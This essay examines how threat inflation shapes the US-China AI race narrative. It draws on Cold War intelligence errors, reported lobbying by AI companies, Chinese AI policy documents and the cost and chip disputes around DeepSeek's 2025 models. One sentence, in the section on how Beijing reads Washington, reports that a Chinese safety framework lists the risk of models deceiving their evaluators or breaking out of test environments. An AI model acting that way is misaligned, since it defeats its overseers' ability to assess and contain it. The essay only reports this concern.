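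Western governments made an even larger error about the Soviet biological weapons program. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then expanded its work on them, much of it inside Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence was suspicious, but some prominent American scientists found the explanation plausible. Western governments did not learn how large the program was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then the program employed tens of thousands of people. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and an aerial image of a data center does not show what its chips are computing.

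The agencies that had been too alarmed in 1964 also gave no warning of India's first nuclear explosion in May 1974. They had focused on China as the trigger for any Indian bomb and assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. After the test, they portrayed India as more eager for an arsenal than it was. Bollfrass thinks they were partly compensating for failing to predict the explosion.

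After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered an Iraqi nuclear weapons program much more advanced than American agencies had believed. In October 2002 the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the program, and after the 2003 invasion American search teams found that it was not. Saddam Hussein had been deliberately vague about his weapons to deter Iran, which made the 2002 error easier to make. Analysts who had been embarrassed by missing one Iraqi program also had good reason to fear missing another.

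The record therefore contains large errors in both directions and doesn't support a rule that intelligence agencies exaggerate. Unequal blame seems to have the most effect just after a painful miss, or when analysts already expect an arms race. A government that applied the same correction to every estimate, such as halving it, would have done well in 1958 and very badly in 1949.

### The "AGI Manhattan Project"

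Private suppliers of estimates have different incentives from intelligence analysts, who may fear blame. A company that warns about a rival may also be selling the remedy. The clearest reported case in AI concerns Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It reports that Altman met US intelligence officials in 2017, warned them of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. According to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), Altman repeated the claim at several meetings. When officials asked for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things," and promised proof that he never supplied. US officials looked into the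 claim and found no evidence of such a project, and one told the magazine that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Kanchwala also reports that Altman emphasized urgency and national competition when talking to government officials, but the need for careful, internationally coordinated development when talking to people worried about safety.

Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* describes another proposal from the same year. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, reportedly suggested playing world powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for the company's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would need to fund the company, so that refusing would seem dangerous. Leaders dropped the plan some months later, after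 employees threatened to quit. If the account is accurate, some people at OpenAI understood that they could make money from a government's fear of its rivals.

Neither Kanchwala nor Landymore includes a reply from Altman or OpenAI to the claim about China. The harshest judgment comes from one unnamed official. Landymore writes that this official concluded Altman had made it all up, but the official's own words don't go that far. Altman might have heard a rumor and repeated it because it was useful. China did publish a national AI plan in July 2017, with the goal of leading the world by 2030, and American technology and defense circles took it seriously. Describing an industrial plan as a secret crash program would still be threat inflation, even if Altman believed it.

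The officials in this story rightly asked for the source of the claim, checked, and found nothing. That check is easier to skip when a claim comes from an official body. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Obsolete searched the commission's 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States pursue it.

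Obsolete claims only that the commission offered no public evidence that China is racing, not that China isn't. Commissioners may have seen secret material, but outsiders could not check that, and Reuters printed Helberg's statement without challenge. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI to the military. He could still be right, but that connection is a reason to ask for evidence beyond his word.

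### The China argument in lobbying

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, examines how the industry uses such claims. Lu presents much of the same material in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. He testified after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

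A clearer example came in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, but he mainly objected that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. The veto therefore doesn't show that the China argument decided the outcome.

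Companies have used the same argument for quite different purposes:

| Who made the argument | What it supported |
|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Defeating SB 1047 |
| American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta | Opposing separate AI laws in each state |
| OpenAI, in comments to the Trump administration in 2025 | Faster data center construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright limits on training data |
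| Scale AI and Palantir | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Anthropic | Tighter limits on chip exports to China |
| Nvidia | Looser limits on chip exports |

Transformer points out that OpenAI's comments mention China more than 30 times and bring it into every proposal. Copyright is the most revealing item in the list, because limits on training data cost OpenAI money and it would want them loosened whether or not China existed. In the last two rows, Anthropic and Nvidia both appeal to winning against China but reach opposite conclusions. Nvidia would like to sell its chips in China, while Anthropic sells no chips and has Chinese competitors that need them.

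An official who hears mostly from companies will hear the China argument attached to whatever each company wants. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. Officials are easier to persuade with this argument when they would be blamed more for letting a rival win than for overestimating one. The companies' estimates of China may still be true, and their leaders may believe them.

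The complaint dates back to at least 2019, when the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed to the growing talk of an "AI arms race." It identified technology companies and the defense establishment as the loudest promoters of the idea.

### When the interested source is right

Some of the people who warn about China have no product to sell. Transformer, despite its criticism, acknowledges that some are true believers with legitimate concerns. Jason Matheny, who helped create the Biden administration's October 2022 export controls, had earlier researched threats to human survival at Oxford. Officials and researchers like him have careers and reputations at stake, but they don't profit from data centers. At least some of them supported the controls because they thought advanced AI might arrive soon and give whoever got it first a lasting advantage.

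People can also profit from beliefs they sincerely hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2024 essay that the survival of the free world was at stake in the contest over AI, and that the United States should spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy. Shortly afterward he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers, and reportedly now manages more than $1.5 billion. Somebody who believed the essay would have made the same investments, so the fund doesn't show that he wrote it as promotion, but it does give him a reason not to change his mind.

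Critics of the race argument have ties of their own. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The race argument is used against AI regulation, so such a funder might want it weakened. But Coefficient Giving has also funded work at RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Transformer lists among the research organizations that shaped Biden's China policy. These ties don't all favor one side, and Transformer discloses them.

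Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony shows why a speaker's motives can't settle whether a warning is accurate. He was trying to avoid regulation when he called Chinese technology companies a real competitive threat, but within a few years TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, had become one of Facebook's most serious competitors. American AI companies that warned Chinese developers were close behind were also broadly right. In 2026, British and American government testers, who have no models to sell, put strong Chinese models only months behind.

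But Zuckerberg's evidence about Chinese competition did not show that Congress should leave facial recognition alone. Companies often present the threat and the remedy as one claim, but a government can accept the threat and reject the remedy. It can also ask for evidence, as officials did with Altman. Outsiders can test a company's claim that a rival's model is six months behind, at least if the rival releases the model. They usually can't test a claim that the rival's government has secretly decided to do whatever it takes to build AGI, so it matters far more who is making that claim and what they want.

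## What is China aiming at, and how do the two countries read each other?

China's government appears to want AI mainly for economic growth and administration, while several leading Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Americans who describe a race with China often treat these as a single aim. Critics accuse them of mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival shares one's own aims and reasons. Chinese officials have a similar problem, because they must infer what Washington wants from American companies' claims and from American limits on chips and models.

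### How mirror-imaging misleads analysts

The best-known warning against mirror-imaging is in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by the CIA veteran Heuer (1999). He describes it as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in the same circumstances. An analyst who starts a thought with "if I were running the Indian Government" is mirror-imaging. Heuer accepts that analysts sometimes have no alternative, because they can't find out how the other side thinks, but he says they should never put much confidence in the result.

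Both of his examples are threats that analysts missed. In 1977 American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed it because South Africa had no enemy it could usefully bomb. South Africa later built six nuclear bombs. When American intelligence failed to predict India's nuclear tests in 1998, Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the failure and blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

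Mirror-imaging can also make a rival look more dangerous than it is. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), American analysts in the 1950s assumed that the Soviet Union would build a large fleet of intercontinental bombers because the United States was building one. The Soviets had little experience of long-range bombing, and the "bomber gap" never appeared. Knowing that an estimate rests on mirror-imaging therefore doesn't tell analysts whether it is too high or too low.

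Abbe (2026), a monograph for American policymakers and security practitioners, applies the warning to China. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-like program to acquire AGI may be an example. Obsolete noted that the commission's report contained little analysis of what China intended. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set a target of a 1 trillion yuan AI industry by that year. Obsolete converts this to about $190 billion, less than the $224 billion Statista projected for the American market alone.

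Someone in Washington in 2024 could easily have taken leading the world in AI to mean reaching AGI first. The officials who wrote China's 2017 AI plan seem to have meant building a large and advanced industry. But they wrote it before ChatGPT existed, so it is poor evidence of what China's leaders want now.

### The case that Beijing isn't racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing toward superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing each other.

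Chinese policy documents give this view a good deal of support. The most detailed is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called AI+, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in August 2025. The State Council wants AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The document lists uses for AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, including crop breeding, factory software and care for the elderly. As Transformer points out, it never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

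Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that AI+ fits the Communist Party's long-standing approach of asking what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country can benefit from electricity without being the first to have it, so officials who think of AI this way have less reason to rush.

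General AI entered national policy in March 2026, when China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities up to 2030. In one sentence, the plan encourages work on several kinds of AI, such as agents and robots, and commits to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and sounds less dramatic than "AGI" does to Americans.

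Readers disagree about what such a brief mention of AGI means. Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed to any approach. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and infers that its drafters probably don't understand what AGI would mean. China's leaders will probably change course slowly if they have considered AGI and decided to wait, but a single convincing demonstration could change their minds if they haven't thought about it much.

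Beijing's use of computing power also looks unlike a crash program. Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralize it, as an American-style, state-led push for AGI would require. The Five-Year Plan includes a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium China who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), explains that the network is meant to send work to underused data centers, many of which local governments built without regard to demand. Scattered data centers are poorly suited to training frontier models, which usually requires a huge number of chips working closely together.

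Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, including money from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Transformer that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration".

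Chan attributes this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to constraints on the industry, so low spending is weak evidence of what China wants. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and less money, and a government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't get enough chips would also push for efficiency. If the United States relaxed its export controls and Chinese spending on very large training runs stayed low, that would be stronger evidence of a lack of interest in AGI.

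Published plans also can't rule out a secret program. The Soviet biological weapons program, for example, stayed largely hidden for years. But a secret AGI program built on today's methods would need many of the chips that Chinese companies are already short of, and it would be hard to take them without the companies noticing.

### What Chinese companies want

Chinese companies state their ambitions much more openly. Transformer acknowledges that the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was the company's goal, months before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite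 as a counterpoint an October 2025 NBC News report about growing Chinese talk of superintelligence.

Wu's company sells cloud computing, so he had a commercial reason to promise enormous advances, just as American executives do. But Alibaba had also pledged 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Its investment is far larger than Zhipu's, so comparing only Zhipu with OpenAI understates the Chinese effort. American companies still spend several times as much.

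Chinese companies don't need a national crash program to build a dangerous system, so Washington could reasonably worry about DeepSeek or Alibaba even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the government. The worry would be different, though, because a company that wants AGI to sell services has to raise money and attract customers, and its government can rein it in, as Beijing did with its large internet companies a few years ago. A state that wanted AGI for military dominance could keep funding the work regardless of losses.

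The Chinese state helps fund AI, but mostly without directing the money toward AGI. In early 2025, the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for the AI industry. The AI+ policy calls for more public funding, long-term capital and government purchasing. A related policy on manufacturing, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), aims for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models. A company that wants AGI can use some of this support to pursue it, since improving a general model also makes it a better factory assistant.

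Company aims may gradually influence state policy too. In DigiChina, CSET's Ben Murphy writes that the Five-Year Plan gives companies a larger role in national technology decisions and gives leading ones more freedom to choose technical routes on state-funded projects. If Beijing keeps doing this, what Wu or Liang wants will become a better guide to what the state funds.

### Other routes to AGI

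William Hannas and his colleagues at CSET have argued in a series of reports that Chinese researchers are pursuing general AI by several routes, including brain-inspired computing and AI that learns by acting in the physical world. If so, outsiders who watch only large language models and the data centers that train them may miss part of the effort.

Other evidence supports Hannas's point that Chinese approaches vary. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that making language models larger will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, argue that true AGI must have a body and interact with the world. The AI+ policy supports exploring several technical paths. In Euclera's English translation, the Five-Year Plan includes a goal to build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system",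 but lists it among brain research projects, next to treatments for brain disease.

This weakens the argument that China's missing data centers show it isn't seeking AGI. Anyone who expects China to pursue AGI the way OpenAI does may also be mirror-imaging, like the analysts who dismissed the South African test site. But no publicly known brain-inspired or robotic system has yet come close to the general abilities of large language models. Chinese research on these routes shows an interest in AGI, but it doesn't show that China is close to AGI or in a hurry to reach it.

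### How much changed in 2026

Chinese policy became more ambitious and more focused on security in 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics writes in DigiChina that the new Five-Year Plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan. The new plan also refers to winning "the strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. Chorzempa finds it strikingly similar to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, since both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to speed up its development and use. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, says the Chinese plan supports exploring very large computing clusters, which could be used to train frontier models.

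Some of the plan's most urgent language may be about chips, however. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China become a leader in AI and other technologies. In Euclera's translation, a promise of "unconventional measures" covers chips, machine tools, basic software and several other technologies, but not AI itself. If both phrases translate the same passage, Beijing's main concern there is its dependence on foreign suppliers.

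Janes reports that the plan also prioritizes the armed forces' move toward what China calls "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems. This goal gives foreign governments good reason to worry about Chinese weapons, but drones and targeting software don't require AGI.

| Part of the 2026 plan | Why it could point to a race for AGI | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring general AI | It makes AGI a national research interest | It keeps an option open cheaply |
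| Very large computing clusters | Frontier training needs them | They can also run services for many customers |
| Urgent measures on chips | Chips limit the size of Chinese models | US export controls made foreign supply unreliable |
| AI in the armed forces | It increases the military value of leading in AI | Current kinds of AI are enough for most of it |

Most of the plan still fits an effort to spread AI widely. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is prioritizing practical uses across the economy over an exclusive focus on frontier innovation. A planner could read parts of the plan, especially the clusters, as preparation for a race, but would have to ignore most of the document to call it a plan for AGI.

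### How Beijing reads Washington

Outsiders know less about how China's leaders see American AI, because Chinese officials seldom discuss it in detail and foreigners write much of the analysis. It seems fairly clear, however, that China's leaders fear the United States could use its most capable models to attack Chinese networks (MacCarthy 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). American officials fear that Chinese users could use the same models to attack American networks, which is partly why they began using export controls to decide who gets access to the models.

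Chinese authorities have long tolerated researchers who use American models through foreign intermediaries. By July 2026, according to MacCarthy, they were telling users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would allow American surveillance. They were also moving toward keeping China's own strongest models closed. Each government could describe its own restrictions as defensive while seeing the other's as preparation for an attack.

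American companies' growing secrecy makes this worse, because Beijing has to guess how close they are to AGI. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Triolo warns that Beijing might take action against Taiwan, which makes these companies' most advanced chips, if it came to believe they had nearly reached AGI. This scenario is speculative, but it shows why a worst-case assessment in Beijing could be as dangerous as one in Washington.

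Chinese officials also have reason to suspect that American safety proposals are partly about containing China. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. China's Foreign Ministry responded that spreading threat narratives and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the ministry was objecting to how Amodei had described China and had taken no position on whether the industry should pace development.

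Amodei's essay paired pacing with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Zhao therefore expects Beijing to judge such proposals by who would gain as well as how much safer they would make AI. Amodei had already given Beijing grounds for suspicion in a 2024 essay, where he described a strategy for democracies to restrict their rivals' access to chips while gaining a superior AI-enhanced military. In January 2025 Axios reported that Biden's senior officials had said privately that every move aimed to keep China from getting ahead in AI.

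Chinese officials may still take the dangers seriously. Zhao notes that a technical committee on cybersecurity has published a safety framework whose listed risks include models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The framework is guidance and doesn't bind companies, but it covers many of the risks American laboratories worry about.

Some Americans are equally suspicious of Chinese safety talk. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at a 2026 panel on international cooperation, the head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project said Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated push against American data centers. He claimed lawmakers calling for more regulation were "walking right into it".

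Chinese officials could be mirror-imaging too. Because the party can direct private companies in China, they might naturally treat Anthropic's proposals as Washington's policy. Yet President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. His administration has also been inconsistent about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction", and officials allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see the looser chip controls as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race. A Chinese planner who assumed the US government had a settled plan to reach superintelligence first would be overestimating how organized it is.

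### Could American talk of a race make China start one?

The worry that talk of a race could itself cause harm is older than ChatGPT. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that the race narrative might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. The current argument is that Chinese leaders will hear Americans say that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate the world, conclude that they can't let the United States get there alone, and start a crash program. Americans would then treat that program as proof that they had been right. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Triolo both warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

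The effect is plausible, and some direct testimony supports part of it. The think tank researcher Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose opening line declares a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, and it concerns safety advocates losing influence rather than the government deciding to build AGI.

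The timing of Chinese policy counts against a strong version of the claim. The State Council issued AI+ nine months after the American commission called for a Manhattan Project and only a month after the AI Action Plan, but AI+ left out AGI. By March 2026, the Five-Year Plan had added only a brief commitment to explore it. Such policies take a long time to draft, so a reaction could still come. But Americans had been describing a race with China since 2017, and eight years later China's national plans still did not include AGI.

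American actions have had a clearer effect. Triolo notes in DigiChina that Chinese officials drafted the previous Five-Year Plan before Washington's sweeping chip controls, and that the new one is much more concerned with securing critical technologies. Schaefer thinks the controls pushed China to get more out of its existing hardware. Fear of losing an AI race helped persuade American officials to adopt the controls, so the race narrative probably did change Chinese policy through them. So far the result has been a drive for self-reliance, which could make a later push for AGI easier.

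American success in building AGI might provoke China more than any speech. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Obsolete republished, described reports from the physicist Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science. After meetings in China in 2024, Hsu reported little interest there in an AI arms race and confidence that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough. Gwern expects that confidence to vanish if the United States builds AGI, because Chinese leaders would then know it was possible and declare a national emergency. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which the United States began for fear of a German bomb and finished even after learning that Germany had no serious program, giving the Soviet Union a powerful reason to build its own bomb.

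If Gwern is right, softer language from Washington would not prevent a race as long as American companies kept moving quickly toward AGI. It might still delay one, and it would strengthen Chinese advocates of caution. The clearest sign that China had begun to race would be an order to pool Chinese companies' chips for one state-directed project. If its best laboratories stopped publishing their work, that would be a more ambiguous sign, since the government might have ordered it out of fear of American cyberattacks.

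## What happened after DeepSeek's releases of January 2025?

In January 2025 many Americans who had assumed that China was years behind in AI began to fear that it had caught up. DeepSeek was still months behind the best American models, and its famous training cost of under $6 million covered only a small part of its spending. American officials and companies then used the episode to argue for quite different policies.

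### Two models and a market crash

DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou that grew out of a quantitative trading business, published its V3 model in late December 2024, but hardly anyone outside the AI field noticed. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claimed performance comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of standard tests, for a training cost of $5.576 million.

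R1, a reasoning model that works through a long chain of steps before it answers, followed on January 20. OpenAI had previewed the first well-known model of this kind, o1, the previous September. According to DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company built R1 by training V3 on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and DeepSeek adjusted it to make the better attempts more likely, rewarding correct answers and the required format without scoring the reasoning itself. During this training, the first version's score on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning of that version tended to mix English and Chinese, so DeepSeek did further training to make it readable in the final model.

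DeepSeek reported these scores for R1 and o1, as percentages:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider (editing code in several languages) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 roughly matched o1 at mathematics but was clearly behind on factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of testing both models itself, because o1 was hard to use from mainland China. R1 also did well on Chatbot Arena, an independent site where people vote between anonymous answers. By January 24 it shared first place there, after the site adjusted its rankings for the style of the answers.

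Western media took nearly a week to cover the releases, according to Goodrich (2025), *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment*, an interview with a technology policy specialist at a University of California research institute. DeepSeek's free app then overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. On Monday, January 27, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17%. This was the biggest one-day loss in value for any American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. US technology stocks together lost about $1 trillion.

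Investors worried that competitive models might need less computing power than expected and that American companies might face stronger Chinese competition, according to RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*. The first worry rested mainly on V3's training cost, which DeepSeek had published a month earlier.

In an essay that week, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that V3 was the real innovation and should have caught people's attention when it came out. He suspected that R1 became famous partly because it showed users its reasoning, which o1 kept hidden. If he is right, the alarm was a response to publicity more than to evidence, since anyone in Washington who read DeepSeek's December report could have raised their estimate of China's abilities then.

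### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated its cost figure of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The main training run took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and the final stage took 5,000.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its training cost estimate excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The estimate also excludes salaries. DeepSeek has its own supercomputer, so an estimate based on rental prices understates its upfront spending. V3 trained on 2,048 chips for just under two months. At about $20,000 a chip, the average price implied by Amodei's essay, the chips would have cost roughly $41 million.

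People who set $5.6 million against the billions that American companies were spending were therefore comparing the cost of one training run with a whole company's budget. Amodei made a fairer comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months before he wrote. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls to about a quarter each year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, which he estimated would halve the training cost again. By this reckoning, training V3 for about an eighth of what the year-old American models had cost would have been normal, and he thought DeepSeek was "on-trend at best". The new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to achieve the expected cost reduction.

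Amodei runs a competitor, so he had an incentive to describe DeepSeek's work as ordinary. It looks much more impressive in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Llama was trained on better chips for 30.84 million GPU hours, about 11 times as many as V3, and performed about as well or worse. Amodei's comparison and this one can both be right, because some American companies were much more efficient than others. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was alarmed enough to set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out what DeepSeek had done.

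The same confusion returned in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with a new figure of $294,000. A Reuters story carried by CTV News set this beside a 2023 remark by Sam Altman that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. But the $294,000 covered only the reasoning stage, not the training of the foundation model, V3. Adding the reported figure for V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still leaves out the costs excluded in the V3 report. Outside estimates of V3's full cost run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

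### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

The dispute over DeepSeek's chips involves several Nvidia models. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the A100 and the more powerful H100. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, and the US government banned that too a year later. In January 2025 Chinese companies could still buy the H20, which is weaker for training but good for running finished models.

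| Who made the claim | What they claimed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2024 | It used 2,048 H800s to train V3 |
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, as cited by Amodei | It held about 50,000 H100s, H800s and H20s in all |
| Goodrich, February 2025 | It bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the ban |
| US officials, June 2025 | It had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the ban |
| Nvidia, June 2025 | It used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s |
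| DeepSeek, September 2025 | It used 512 H800s for R1, and A100s for early experiments |

Most of these claims are compatible. A company can own 50,000 chips, use 2,048 of them for one training run, and use the rest for experiments and customers' queries. The main disagreement is about the H100s, because any that DeepSeek owned in mainland China would almost certainly have been smuggled. Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China, so it had reason to deny that DeepSeek had smuggled chips. The officials, who were responsible for the export controls, told Reuters about the H100s but published no proof. DeepSeek's September disclosure concerned only A100s, which it could have bought legally in 2021, so it doesn't settle whether the company had H100s.

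Amodei's own error shows how easily such estimates can grow, even when nobody intends to exaggerate. In interviews he had said that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s, which he corrected in a footnote to his essay. He had assumed that "Hopper", Nvidia's name for a whole generation of chips, meant the H100, its best-known model, which was banned. The 50,000 chips were in fact a mix of Hopper models, many of them legal. People who heard the interviews may never have seen the footnote.

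If SemiAnalysis's higher chip count was right, DeepSeek's chips cost about $1 billion, and it had perhaps a third to a half as many as the major American AI companies. That would make DeepSeek a serious, well-equipped competitor. But it would not have shown that a small team with little hardware could match Silicon Valley, which is what had frightened investors.

However many chips DeepSeek had, it seems to have been short of them. It stopped accepting new users soon after R1 became popular and blamed cyberattacks, but Goodrich thought DeepSeek more likely lacked the computing power to serve them all. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

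### The Sputnik comparison

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 a "Sputnik moment", and commentators and analysts quickly took up the phrase. President Trump reacted more calmly. On the day of the crash, he told House Republicans that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call for our industries" and that they should be "laser-focused" on competing. But he also called cheaper AI a positive development, since American companies might get the same results without spending billions. Meyer (2025), in Fortune, thought the news had blindsided both his administration and investors.

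David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited R1 to defend Trump's repeal of President Biden's order on AI safety. He said R1 showed that the race would be very competitive, and that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 1*. Trump had repealed the order on January 20, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the crash, and he issued a replacement on January 23. Fear of DeepSeek can't explain either decision, although fear of China in general may have contributed.

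Huw Roberts, who wrote RUSI's commentary, saw few meaningful parallels with the launch of Sputnik in 1957. He thought a true Sputnik moment would require China to overtake the United States, which DeepSeek had not done. He thought China could still do so by adopting AI faster across its economy or by succeeding with a different kind of AI. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* suggests that the better parallel is 2016, when a program from Google's DeepMind beat a human champion at the board game Go and the Chinese government realized how far ahead the Americans were. On this view, DeepSeek is a product of China's fear of American AI.

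In one respect, the comparison with Sputnik fits better than its critics allow. Sputnik was a real Soviet achievement, and within a year it helped produce an enormous overestimate of the Soviet missile force. DeepSeek's models were also a real achievement, and some people drew equally hasty conclusions from them.

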